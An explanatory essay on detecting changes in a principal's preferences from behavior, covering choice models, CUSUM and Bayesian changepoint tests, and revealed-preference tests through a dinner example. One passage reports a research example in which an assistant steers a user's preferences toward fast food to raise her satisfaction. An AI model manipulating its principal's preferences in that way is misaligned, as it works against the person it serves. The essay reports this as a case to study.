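# Detecting shifts in a principal's preferences from observed behavior

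## How preferences show in choices, and four reasons why choices change

An AI agent can order groceries, answer mail or book travel for the same person over months or years. That person is called the agent's principal. The agent should do what the principal prefers, but it cannot observe preferences directly and must infer them from behavior. This inference gets harder with time, because the principal's preferences may change and nothing in the record marks when they did. Work on detecting such changes comes from statistics, economics and machine learning, and philosophy contributes accounts of what a preference is.

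The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone rates one thing above another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, without reference to the mind. Under that definition, every change in someone's pattern of choices is a change of preference. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) instead treats preferences as mental states that cause choices when conditions allow. An agent needs something like this second view because it allows choices to change while the underlying preference stays the same. A preference shift is therefore a lasting change in how the principal ranks outcomes, with circumstances and beliefs held fixed.

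### What the agent observes

A principal may show a preference by picking one of two dishes, striking an item from a shopping list, writing "no more fish", or ignoring a suggestion. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that an agent can treat nearly all such behavior as choice from a set of options. To do this, the agent needs a guess at what else the person could have done and a way to translate each option into outcomes. When someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it continue, so the robot can conclude that the person preferred stopping it to whatever it would have done next. For a correction, the alternatives are the other possible corrections, and for an instruction, they are the other things the person might have said. A robot told to keep out of the water could comply by never moving, but it can infer that the person doesn't want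 this, because someone who wanted it to stand still would have asked for that.

The weak point in inferring preferences from choices is that the agent often has to guess what the options were. This is hardest when the principal does nothing. Leaving the assistant's grocery order alone looks like a choice against editing it, but if the principal never opened the order, she made no choice. Such silence is common. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, starts from the social-media histories of 200 real users, and almost 64% of its roughly one million recorded events are skips, where the user scrolled past something. A skip may mean dislike, or only that the user was busy or distracted, so *PersonaMem-v3* never infers a dislike from a single skip. It counts repeated skips instead, gives an implicit signal half the weight of an explicit one, and requires a support score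 of 50 to accept a lasting preference on implicit evidence, compared with 20 on explicit evidence. Those numbers are tuned to the benchmark's own data and shouldn't be reused for dinner orders, but an agent that gives silence as much weight as explicit signals will misread its principal.

### The logistic choice model

People are also inconsistent. Someone who likes meat better still orders the lentils now and then, and a model in which people always take what they like best would have to treat each such evening as a change of mind. The standard remedy is the logistic choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. For two options A and B:

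P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is the principal's reward function, or utility, which gives each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes she prefers. Only the difference between the two options' utilities affects her choice, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Beta sets how closely her choices follow that difference. At beta = 0 she picks as if by coin flip, regardless of her preferences, and as beta grows without limit she picks the option she prefers every time. A low beta therefore means a lot of choice noise, which is variation in choices that reflects no difference in preference.

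With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(beta × utility). Jeon and colleagues derive this form by assuming only that, on average, the person gets within some margin of the best available outcome. A wider margin gives a lower beta. Under this model, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, which seems about right for choosing dinner. But this simple form of the model doesn't account for habit, or for a dish that appeals mainly because she hasn't had it for a week.

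### Dinner: from 80% to 50%

Suppose an assistant offers its principal a meat dish and a vegetarian dish every evening. For months she picks meat on 80% of evenings. Later she picks it on 50%.

In the logistic model, 80% corresponds to a value of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, for beta times the utility difference, and 50% corresponds to zero. The agent can work out that product from the choices but not its two factors, which is why beta and utility are hard to separate. And the fall has at least four possible explanations:

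1. The principal's preferences changed. She now likes the vegetarian dish as much as the meat.
2. The fall is chance, or she has started choosing carelessly.
3. Her circumstances or beliefs changed. She has guests who don't eat meat, the price of meat went up, or a doctor advised her to cut down.
4. The assistant caused it. Some weeks ago it began to list the vegetarian dish first.

There is decent evidence that preferences change within a few weeks. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an event they expected in the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. Of the 470 events that went ahead, 17.5% came with a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a two-point threshold, the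 figure rises to 45.7%. Ratings are noisy, so some of this movement may not reflect real change, and 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they don't represent the general public. Still, an agent that expects a principal's preferences to stay the same for a year is probably wrong about some of them.

It is easy to underestimate how much choices vary by chance. Suppose the principal's preferences haven't changed, and she still picks meat with probability 0.8, independently each evening. The probability that she picks it five times or fewer in any stretch of ten evenings is about 3%. A year contains 36 separate stretches of that length, so the agent should expect to see roughly one such result a year even though her preferences are the same. Over twenty evenings, the probability of a share of 50% or less drops to about 0.3%. Carelessness, unlike chance, can have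 a lasting effect on the share. If a stressful job halves her beta without changing her tastes, the share of meat settles at 67%.

Beliefs can also change in less obvious ways than through a doctor's advice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, point out that people often learn while an algorithm observes them. They may get to know the environment, come to understand the instructions, or discover what they like, such as a genre of music they had never tried. In one of their simulations, an algorithm had to identify the true reward function among 25 candidates, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the algorithm assumed that a learning agent's behavior was fixed, it assigned the right answer a probability barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The learners were simulated, but the same mistake would be easy to make with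 a person choosing dinner. If a principal tries the vegetarian dish for the first time in March and likes it, she has arguably learned a fact about the dish, but to an observer her taste seems to have changed.

The assistant can affect the principal's choices in two ways. If she is tired and taps whatever comes first, the new order of the list changes her choices but not her preferences. If she has come to like lentils after two months of eating them, her preferences have shifted, and the assistant caused the shift. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a less innocent case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits,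 and Alice ends up content with routine fast food. They model such cases with reward functions that the AI's actions can change. A record of Alice's orders would show that her taste changed, but not why.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same change. The principal may switch from meat to lentils in January because of her doctor's advice. By June she may have lost her appetite for meat and keep eating lentils even if the doctor withdraws the advice.

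### Basic and derived preferences

A preference for the vegetarian dish tonight usually rests on something else, such as a wish that animals not suffer. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental, or basic, if no other preference grounds or justifies it, and derived if it follows from other preferences together with beliefs. In their example, you don't care which of two lottery tickets you get until you learn that the left one has won. You then prefer the left one because you wanted a winning ticket all along. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and she may well stop buying it if she stops believing this.

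The same mechanism can produce the whole fall from 80% to 50%. Suppose the principal enjoys meat but cares about how the animals lived. For illustration, let her utility be 2 for meat from well-treated animals, −2 for meat from badly treated animals and 0 for the vegetarian dish, and set beta to 1. In decision theory, an option's value is its expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If she is 85% sure that the farm treats its animals well, meat is worth 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2 = 1.4 to her, and the logistic model predicts that she chooses it on 80% of evenings. Then she reads a newspaper report about the farm and her confidence falls to 50%. Meat is now worth 0, the same as the vegetarian dish, so she picks it half the time. She has lost her derived preference for the meat dish without any change in her basic preferences.

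The distinction may not affect the menu in the short run, since she wants meat less often either way, but it does affect what the assistant should expect next. Her old choices should come back if the report turns out to be false or the assistant finds a better farm, but not if she has simply lost her taste for meat.

When a basic preference changes, it can be unclear how the rest of the ranking changes with it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who used to rank three brands of mustard A, B, C now prefers C to A. The new order might be C, A, B or C, B, A, and the reversal doesn't settle which. Likewise, an assistant that sees the principal start to choose the vegetarian dish over the meat dish can't tell from that alone where the fish now ranks.

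New information can change a principal's preferences, so knowing that the principal learned something is not enough to explain why a choice changed. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. The news changed the person without giving them a reason, based on their earlier preferences, to avoid parties.

Some economists doubt that basic preferences ever change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, combined with changes in prices, income and information, can explain everything that looks like a change of taste, including addiction and fashion. On their account, people who follow fashion have always wanted social distinction, and only the clothes that provide it change. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that one can nearly always build such a model, but often only by adding assumptions as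 arbitrary as the change of taste they replace. They add that heroin acts on the nervous system, in which preferences reside, so it would be surprising if it left them all intact. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, but they also concede a point that matters to an agent, which is that much of the behavior it will ever see can be explained by either constant or changed basic preferences.

### How a change can run over time

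A fall from 80% to 50% can be abrupt or gradual. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, distinguish these two patterns. In a shift, the process behind the choices changes abruptly at a change point, as when the principal watches a documentary on Sunday and eats differently from Monday. In drift, it changes gradually, perhaps by a percentage point a week. The paper's example of a shift is two people who share one music account. The choices on the account change abruptly whenever the other person logs in, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

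Taste in music can also vary with the time of year, which Kolpaczki and colleagues count as drift. For an agent in service for years, recurring change deserves its own category. If a principal wants stews every winter and salads every summer, the yearly pattern stays the same, and what the agent learned last December becomes useful again this December. An agent that discards old evidence whenever the season changes has to relearn these preferences twice a year.

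Other changes in choices come from a change in context. Suppose the principal picks meat on 80% of the evenings she eats alone and on 20% of the evenings when a vegetarian friend visits. While the friend lives abroad, the overall share is 80%. Once the friend moves back and comes to dinner every other evening, the overall share falls to 50%, even though the share in each context is the same as before.

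How common each pattern is depends on the domain, and good counts are rare. *PersonaMem-v3* sorts 1,554 sustained user interests by how engagement developed. In 77% the user kept coming back to the same topic, 13% were fading, 8% were emerging, and about 1% were short bursts. The data cover only 30 days, which is too short to show slow drift or seasonal changes, and engagement may fade because the feed stopped offering a topic. *PersonaMem-v3* also separates enduring preferences from wants that expire by themselves, such as an interest in cruises that ends with the cruise.

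### Between check-ins

An agent with a long mandate needs to detect preference shifts from behavior because it is meant to act without checking in with its principal every evening. The assistant plans the week's menu on Sunday, buys the food and perhaps signs up for a monthly delivery from the butcher, based on what it learned earlier. The principal also doesn't reliably announce changes. Li and colleagues describe a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct advice, but never says so. Her most recent statement about how she likes to talk is now out of date, so an assistant that remembers and follows it will serve her badly.

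A longer record can make this worse. Jeon and colleagues combine observations by multiplying their probabilities under a single reward function, which is sound as long as that function doesn't change. If the principal chose meat on 80% of 300 evenings and then on 50% of the next 30, the pooled share is still 77%, and an assistant that plans by it will keep buying meat for someone who has wanted it only half the time for the past month. But if those 30 evenings reflect chance or a month of house guests, an assistant that resets its estimate to 50% discards 300 evenings of good evidence.

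## Change-point tests on a stream of choices

An assistant that pools 330 evenings keeps buying meat for too long, and one that uses only the last 30 may be reacting to chance. Change-point tests give an assistant a rule for when to drop the old estimate. They come from factory quality control, where an inspector samples items from a production line and wants to know quickly when the line goes out of adjustment. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, quotes a popular book he co-wrote, which describes the task as determining "that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations".

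The tests are sequential, meaning that the assistant decides after each choice whether to raise an alarm. Two numbers describe a test's performance. The false-alarm interval is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Making a test more sensitive shortens both. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average rises very slightly at observation 500. With the alarm threshold at 2, the test detected the rise 60 observations later. With the threshold at 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

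### CUSUM

The best-known test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It compares two descriptions of the principal. In the old one she picks meat with probability 0.8, and in the new one with probability 0.5. Each evening the assistant divides the probability of her choice under the new description by its probability under the old one and takes the logarithm. The result, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive when the choice fits the new description better. The assistant then does the following:

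1. If she picked meat, add ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 to a running sum. If she picked the vegetarian dish, add ln(0.5/0.2) = +0.92.
2. If the sum is now below zero, set it to zero.
3. If the sum has reached the threshold, here ln 1000 = 6.9, raise an alarm.

Suppose the sum is at zero and she picks vegetarian, meat, vegetarian, meat, meat, meat. The sum goes to 0.92, 0.45, 1.36, 0.89 and 0.42, and then back to zero, because 0.42 − 0.47 is negative. Eight vegetarian dinners in a row would set off the alarm, and so would 15 vegetarian and 14 meat dinners in any order.

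While she picks meat 80% of the time, the sum loses 0.19 an evening on average, and the reset in step 2 keeps it near zero. Once she picks meat half the time, it gains 0.22 an evening on average. Without the reset, a long period without change would delay detection of a later shift. The sum would stand near −58 after 300 ordinary evenings and would take about 260 evenings of changed behavior to climb back to zero. The reset also helps date the change, because the last evening on which the sum stood at zero is the maximum-likelihood estimate of when the old behavior ended.

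### How long detection takes

After a change, the sum rises on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new choices are from the old ones. For two dishes, with a meat share of p before the change and q after it, the divergence is

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) / D

For a fall from 80% to 50%, D is 0.223. With a false-alarm interval of 1,000 choices, the delay is 6.9/0.223, or about 31 choices. For a fall to 70%, D is only 0.028 and the delay about 245 choices, so a third of the fall takes eight times as long to detect. What this means in practice depends on how often the choice comes up:

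| Meat share falls from 80% to | Choices needed | One choice a day | One choice a week | One choice a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 1 month | 7 months | 31 years |
| 70% | 245 | 8 months | 4.7 years | 245 years |

For daily dinners, the first row is tolerable. For a weekly choice, such as what to do on Saturday, the assistant could accept a false alarm every 100 choices, or roughly every two years, and cut the detection delay from 31 weeks to 21. For a choice made once a year, such as an insurance plan, no setting helps, because even a test designed for a false alarm every ten years would take about ten years to detect the change.

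Because the formula is logarithmic, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Raising the false-alarm interval from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only ten evenings to the 31. The delay also depends on the starting share. A fall from 98% to 88% is also ten points, but it takes about 57 choices to detect rather than 245, because someone who almost never ordered the vegetarian dish gives a clear signal when she starts to. Choice noise therefore slows detection, since a principal with a low beta starts with shares closer to 50%.

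The formula gives only the leading term, and it is conservative for this example. If the evenings are independent, a direct calculation for the threshold of 6.9 gives a delay of about 30 evenings, close to the formula, but a false-alarm interval of about 10,000 evenings rather than 1,000. A threshold of 4.7 would reduce the interval to about 1,000 evenings and the delay to about 20. An assistant that knows both rates can tune the threshold by such a calculation or by simulation. The threshold of 6.9, or ln 1000, guarantees an interval of at least 1,000 evenings for any pair of rates, provided the assumed old rate is correct.

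In 1971 Lorden judged tests by their worst case, meaning the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time, after the least helpful run of choices. According to *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026), he found that for long false-alarm intervals no test can have a shorter worst-case delay than the formula above gives, and in 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal by this standard. Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for every false-alarm interval. So if a month seems too long to wait, a better algorithm won't help much, and the assistant has to accept more false alarms or get more informative observations. But the optimality result assumes that both rates are known and that the choices are independent, and neither is usually true of a person's dinners.

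### When the new rate is unknown

An assistant may know the old meat share well but can hardly know the new one in advance. The CUSUM above rises on average only when the meat share is below about 66%. If the share falls only to 70%, the sum still drifts downward on average, and the alarm goes off only after a chance run of vegetarian dinners. The test still works well if the share falls further than expected. After a drop to 20%, the alarm comes in about 11 evenings, compared with 8 for a test designed for that drop. The assistant needs a second sum to detect a rise in the meat share.

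The generalized likelihood ratio test, or GLR, removes the need to guess. For every possible starting date, it asks which new rate would best explain the choices since then, and it compares that rate with the old one. With two dishes, the best-fitting rate is simply the observed share since that date. The test statistic is therefore

the largest value, over all starting dates, of (evenings since that date) × D(share since that date, old share)

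where D is the same divergence as before. If she picked meat on 10 of the last 20 evenings, this stretch contributes 20 × 0.223 = 4.5, which isn't enough. A stretch of 31 evenings with meat half the time contributes 6.9. As it happens, 31 meat dinners in a row contribute 6.9 as well, so the test also detects a rise.

Because the test picks the best of many rates, it is more likely to raise a false alarm by chance, so it needs a somewhat higher threshold for the same false-alarm interval. It also has no simple running update like CUSUM's, so the assistant has to go back over all starting dates every evening. This is easy for one dinner record but takes a lot of computation with large amounts of data. A common shortcut is to consider only a window of recent starting dates. Xie and colleagues report that the shortened test can still be optimal for long false-alarm intervals in certain cases,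 if the window size is chosen to fit the false-alarm rate. However, a small window makes small shifts harder to detect. Ninety evenings at exactly 70% contribute only 90 × 0.028 = 2.5, which is below the threshold. After a fall to 70%, a test limited to 90 evenings therefore raises an alarm only after a stretch with unusually few meat dinners, such as 56 out of 90 instead of the expected 63.

Another approach averages the likelihood ratio over many possible new rates instead of using only the rate that fits best. When the average time between false alarms is long, this mixture approach reaches the optimal detection delay with almost any choice of weights. Bandit algorithms also use such detectors to determine when to restart learning.

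The same tests can use ratings, such as the principal's rating of each dinner on a scale from 0 to 1. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) randomly converts each rating to a "yes" or a "no", so a rating of 0.7 becomes a "yes" with probability 0.7 and a "no" otherwise. The resulting series has the same average as the ratings, but the random conversion adds noise, so an assistant with good ratings loses some information.

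### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM and GLR raise an alarm when they detect a change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that instead gives a probability for each possible run length, the time the current behavior has lasted. If the principal's behavior last changed 12 evenings ago, the run length is 12.

Before seeing any choices, the assistant has to assume how often changes happen. The hazard rate H is the probability that the current run ends at a given step. If changes come on average every λ evenings and are equally likely at any time, H is 1/λ. The assistant starts with a run length of zero and updates its probabilities every evening:

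1. For each run length, compute the predictive probability of tonight's choice, using only the choices made during that run. If every meat share was equally likely at the start of a run, a run of r evenings with m meat dinners gives meat a probability of (m + 1)/(r + 2).
2. For the case that the run continues, multiply the probability of each run length by the predictive probability and by 1 − H. The run is now one evening longer.
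3. For the case that the run ends, multiply the same two probabilities by H instead and add up the results for all run lengths. This sum belongs to run length zero.
4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

A run of 300 evenings with 240 meat dinners predicts meat with a probability of 79.8%, while a run of length zero predicts it with 50%. When the principal starts to choose vegetarian more often, the long run predicts her choices worse than the short ones, and probability moves to the short runs. This takes at least a few evenings. With a constant hazard H, run length zero always has probability H, whatever she chose tonight, so an assistant can't use that probability to detect a change. It should look at the total probability of all short runs instead.

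To forecast tomorrow's choice, the assistant averages the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives equal weight to a long run with an 80% chance of meat and a short run with a 50% chance, it predicts meat with a probability of 65%. This way, it doesn't have to choose between keeping 300 evenings of evidence and discarding them. The forecast may well be more useful than an alarm for planning a week's shopping.

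The assumed hazard determines how readily the assistant detects a change. Suppose the old rate is known to be 80%, the principal starts picking each dish half the time on some evening, and the assistant compares only a change on that evening with no change. If the assistant expects a change every 50 evenings, the two become equally likely after about 24 evenings. If it expects one a year, this takes about 34 evenings, and if it expects one every ten years, about 45. The full method also counts changes on neighboring dates, so it reaches even odds somewhat sooner. The hazard thus affects the delay in much the same way as the threshold in CUSUM, and a tenfold difference again changes it by around ten evenings.

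It isn't obvious how to choose the hazard. Adams and MacKay use a single value of λ for each example, using 250 for well-drilling measurements and for daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters. An assistant has little data on how often one person's tastes change, and different preferences probably need different values. A constant hazard also makes a change as likely the day after the last one as a year later. The hazard can instead depend on the run length, but run length doesn't capture seasonal changes well, such as a principal switching to stews every November.

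An older Bayesian test, from Albert Shiryaev in 1963, covers the case where both rates are known. It tracks the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when this probability is high enough. If the date of the change follows the assumed hazard, no other test with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

### Slow drift

All of these tests assume that behavior is constant, then jumps, then is constant again. Suppose the meat share falls steadily from 80% to 50% over 30 weeks. For the first 14 weeks, the share is above 66% and the CUSUM designed for 50% tends to fall rather than rise. The average path of the sum reaches the threshold around week 26, when the share is 54%. Random variation usually triggers the alarm a little earlier, but the assistant will still have bought too much meat for months.

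An assistant that keeps updating its baseline can do even worse. If it compares each new choice with the average of the last 90 evenings, the baseline follows the drift and is never more than about six points behind. With a gap that small, evidence builds up so slowly that the alarm may never go off. The assistant can fix this by also keeping an old baseline, such as the share in the first three months of service, and testing against both.

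Xie and colleagues describe dynamic CUSUM, a version for changes that pass through several stages, such as a month at 70% followed by a lasting 50%. It tries different stage lengths, so they don't have to be known in advance. A few stages can approximate a gradual change, but the assistant still has to specify the distribution of choices in each stage.

### Choices that depend on earlier choices

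Dinner choices often depend on earlier ones, because people eat leftovers and get tired of dishes. Suppose the principal picks the vegetarian dish with probability 0.6 if she had it the evening before and with probability 0.1 if she had meat. She still picks meat on 80% of evenings in the long run. But a run of at least eight vegetarian dinners, which is enough to set off the CUSUM, begins about once every 450 evenings, compared with about once every 490,000 if her choices were independent. False alarms are therefore far more frequent than the test was designed to allow, even though neither her tastes nor her average share of meat has changed.

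The standard fix replaces the probability of each choice with its probability given the earlier choices. A second vegetarian dinner in a row is then much weaker evidence of a change, because under the old behavior one such dinner already made another likely. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM with this fix is again optimal for long false-alarm intervals, if the data meet some regularity conditions. But the assistant needs to know how tonight's choice depends on yesterday's, both before and after the change.

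*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes that requirement for yes/no choices that each depend only on the previous one. Its test guarantees the false-alarm interval and does not require the probabilities on either side of the change. The test also responds to changes in the pattern that do not alter the share. If the principal starts to cook double portions and eats the same dish two evenings running, the test will eventually and correctly raise an alarm, even though she likes meat exactly as much as before. The guarantee does not hold if her choices depend on the last three dinners rather than only the last one.

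### An unknown baseline

CUSUM takes the old share of 80% as given, but a new assistant has to estimate it. If the principal's true share is 60%, there is a 5% chance that she picks meat on 16 or more of the first 20 evenings. If the assistant then sets its baseline to 80%, the sum will rise by about 0.08 an evening and raise an alarm roughly every 80 evenings, even though her behavior hasn't changed.

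The main test of Saha and Ramdas deals with this by measuring the evidence against every possible constant share. For each share, it adds up the evidence from every starting date. It raises an alarm only when the evidence against every share is strong, which means that no unchanging principal explains the record well. This guarantees the false-alarm interval whatever the true baseline is.

The guarantee makes the test slower. In one of their simulations, the share rises from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, and the threshold guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 100,000 observations. The formula gives a delay of 132 observations with a known baseline, while the test with an unknown baseline had a median delay of 314. Even 3,500 observations don't rule out a constant share a few points above 30%, and the new choices look less unusual compared with such a share.

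Early changes are harder to detect, and no algorithm can fix this. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on detection for tests that keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. In the dinner example, with that level at 0.1%, if the share falls from 80% to 50% after only ten evenings, such a test has at most a 38% chance of ever detecting the change, because the record looks too much like that of someone who has always liked both dishes equally. The assistant therefore has to learn about a change in the second week of service in some other way, or it will treat the new behavior as the original one. The second outcome is harmless for most purposes, since its estimate of what she likes now will be about right.

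A baseline is harder still to describe when the record consists of messages or other complex data rather than yes/no choices. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) presents a test that needs no model of the data before or after the change. It scores each new observation and ranks it against all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks is evidence of a change. Older tests of this kind kept accumulating results from the whole period before the change, much like a CUSUM without the reset, so their delay could grow in proportion to the length of that period. The new test starts a separate calculation at every possible change date. In a simulation with late changes, it detected them up to about 350 times faster than the older tests, and as the interval between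 false alarms grows, its delay approaches the one given by the formula for known rates. It still assumes independent observations, so it doesn't solve the problem of leftovers.

The same paper points out that the false-alarm interval has a weakness because it is only an average. A test that raises a false alarm on the first evening half the time and otherwise waits 2,000 evenings has an interval of about 1,000, but nobody would want to use it. The new tests in both papers also limit early false alarms. With an interval of 1,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 30 evenings is at most 3%. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) developed the framework behind these guarantees. The framework also covers changes in the average of a bounded quantity, such as a rating, without assuming that the observations are independent and identically distributed.

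### Many preferences at once

An assistant monitors other preferences besides dinner. Suppose it monitors 50, each with one choice a day and an average of 1,000 days between false alarms. If the false alarms are independent, one comes about every 20 days, and a principal who gets a pointless question that often may stop answering.

To get back to one false alarm in 1,000 days overall, each test must average only one in 50,000 days. This raises the threshold by ln 50, about 3.9, from 6.9 to 10.8. The delay for a fall from 80% to 50% grows from 31 days to 48, and for a fall to 70% from 245 days to 384. The increase is moderate for watching 50 times as much, but it adds the most days for small shifts, which were already slow to detect.

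The assistant can detect a change sooner when several preferences shift together. A principal who becomes a vegetarian changes what she orders for lunch, which restaurants she picks and what she puts on the shopping list. If five daily habits each go from 80% to 50% on the same day, and the assistant adds up their evidence, the sum rises five times as fast and reaches 6.9 in about a week. Xie and colleagues review ways to combine many streams when nobody knows in advance which ones will change, such as assuming each has a small probability of being affected. If only one of 50 streams changes, adding up all 50 can hide the change in the noise from the other 49. Choices also have to be distinct to count as separate evidence; a shopping list for tonight's dinner mostly repeats the dinner choice.

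### What an alarm leaves open

A change-point test uses only the choices, so two causes that produce the same choices trigger the same alarm on the same evening. Whether the principal has lost her taste for meat or read a worrying report about the farm, her meat share falls from 80% to 50%, and CUSUM takes about a month to detect the fall. The same is true if the assistant caused the fall by listing the vegetarian dish first. Carelessness differs only in degree. If a stressful job halves her beta and the meat share settles at 67%, a GLR test needs about 140 evenings to detect the change. Of the four explanations for a fall, the test addresses only chance, which an alarm makes unlikely but does not rule out.

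The estimated date of the change can help identify its cause. If the sum was last zero on March 3 and the assistant reordered the menu on March 2, the new order is an obvious candidate. But the date is uncertain by days or weeks, and a month usually contains more than one possible cause.

The assistant can sometimes also split the record by situation and keep a separate CUSUM, with its own baseline, for each. When the vegetarian friend moves back and comes to dinner every other evening, a single CUSUM for all evenings raises an alarm after about a month. Separate sums for evenings with the friend and evenings alone would stay near zero, because the principal's choices in each situation are the same as before. Some recent monitors build on this idea to distinguish a change in situations from a change in the choices made in them. Splitting works only for circumstances that the assistant records,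 which can include who came to dinner but probably not what the principal read in the newspaper.

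## Revealed-preference tests for a change of utility

Economists can test whether any single utility function could have produced all of a person's purchases. The test takes prices and budgets into account, which CUSUM doesn't, and it doesn't assume a formula for utility, which the logistic model does. If no utility function could have produced the purchases, either her preferences changed or she didn't always buy what she liked best.

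### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose the assistant buys six dinners a week for the principal. At first a vegetarian dinner costs 1 and a meat dinner costs 2, and the principal wants two vegetarian dinners and four with meat. Some months later the prices have swapped, and she wants four vegetarian dinners and two with meat. If we list vegetarian dinners first, she chooses (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 10 each time.

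In the first week, the basket she bought later would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. She could have bought it and had money left over for more food, but she turned it down. In the later week, the first basket would have cost 8, and she turned that down too. No stable utility function can explain both purchases, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

The general rule uses p_t for the prices in period t, x_t for the basket she bought then, and p_t · x for the cost of any basket x at those prices. If p_t · x_t ≥ p_t · x_s, she could have afforded x_s when she bought x_t, so her purchase directly reveals that she likes x_t at least as much. Such comparisons can form chains: if she chose A over B and B over C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, then requires the following:

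if the purchases reveal a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or through a chain, then p_s · x_s ≤ p_s · x_t

In words, when she bought the basket she ranks lower, the one she ranks higher must not have been cheaper.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly what a stable utility requires. If a finite record satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing utility function under which every basket was the best she could afford. If the record violates GARP, there is no such function. Afriat's theorem also gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check by linear programming. There must be numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t above zero, such that for every pair of periods

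u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t)

Here u_t is the utility of the basket bought in period t, and λ_t is the utility of one more unit of money then. For the two weeks of dinners, the inequalities are u_2 ≤ u_1 − 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Because the test assumes so little about utility, it misses many changes in preferences. If prices never change, no record can violate GARP. Suppose the principal goes from eight meat dinners in ten to five in ten while the prices of both dishes stay the same. A utility function equal to the cost of the basket fits this record, because it makes her indifferent between all baskets that use up her budget. That is an absurd account of her tastes, but the test doesn't rule it out. So the fall from 80% to 50%, which CUSUM detects in about a month, would pass this test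 for as long as prices stayed the same.

### How much waste would explain a violation

GARP also makes no allowance for mistakes. Afriat's efficiency index, which economists usually call the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest number e between 0 and 1 for which some utility function ranks each basket she bought at least as high as every basket that would have cost at most e times what she spent. An index of 1 means the record satisfies GARP.

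In the dinner example the index is 0.8. She spent 10 each time and the rejected basket cost 8, so the contradiction disappears once the test stops comparing her purchases with baskets costing more than 8. The record therefore fits a principal with stable tastes who wastes up to 20% of her budget as well as it fits one whose tastes changed.

Whether 20% is a believable amount of waste depends on how consistently people usually shop. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average index of 0.946 for 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, based on two years of monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. In the laboratory studies it cites, averages range from 0.881 to 0.979. An index of 0.8 from only two purchases would be unusual, which makes a change of taste more plausible. But 84.5% of the supermarket customers had at least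 one violation, so an assistant that treated every violation as a preference shift would find one in most customers.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether customers' preferences differed between two sets of months. They calculated each customer's index for each set separately and for both together. If one utility function fits the combined record worse than separate functions fit the two sets, preferences may have changed. However, a longer record has more opportunities for contradiction, so combining any two sets tends to lower the index. They therefore repeated the calculation with 100 random splits of the same months. Combining spring with fall lowered the index by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.009 for random splits, a statistically significant difference. Combining 2019 with 2020 lowered it by 0.021, compared with 0.019 for random splits, a difference that could be due to chance.

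An assistant would do well to copy the random splits, but these differences are averages over more than a thousand people, and a gap of 0.003 would be hard to detect in one principal's record. The seasonal difference also may not reflect a change of taste. Customers leaned toward vegetables in spring, and Chen and colleagues suggest that vegetables are freshest then or that people make resolutions after the Chinese New Year. If freshness is the reason, customers could have bought more vegetables because the product was better, with no change in their tastes.

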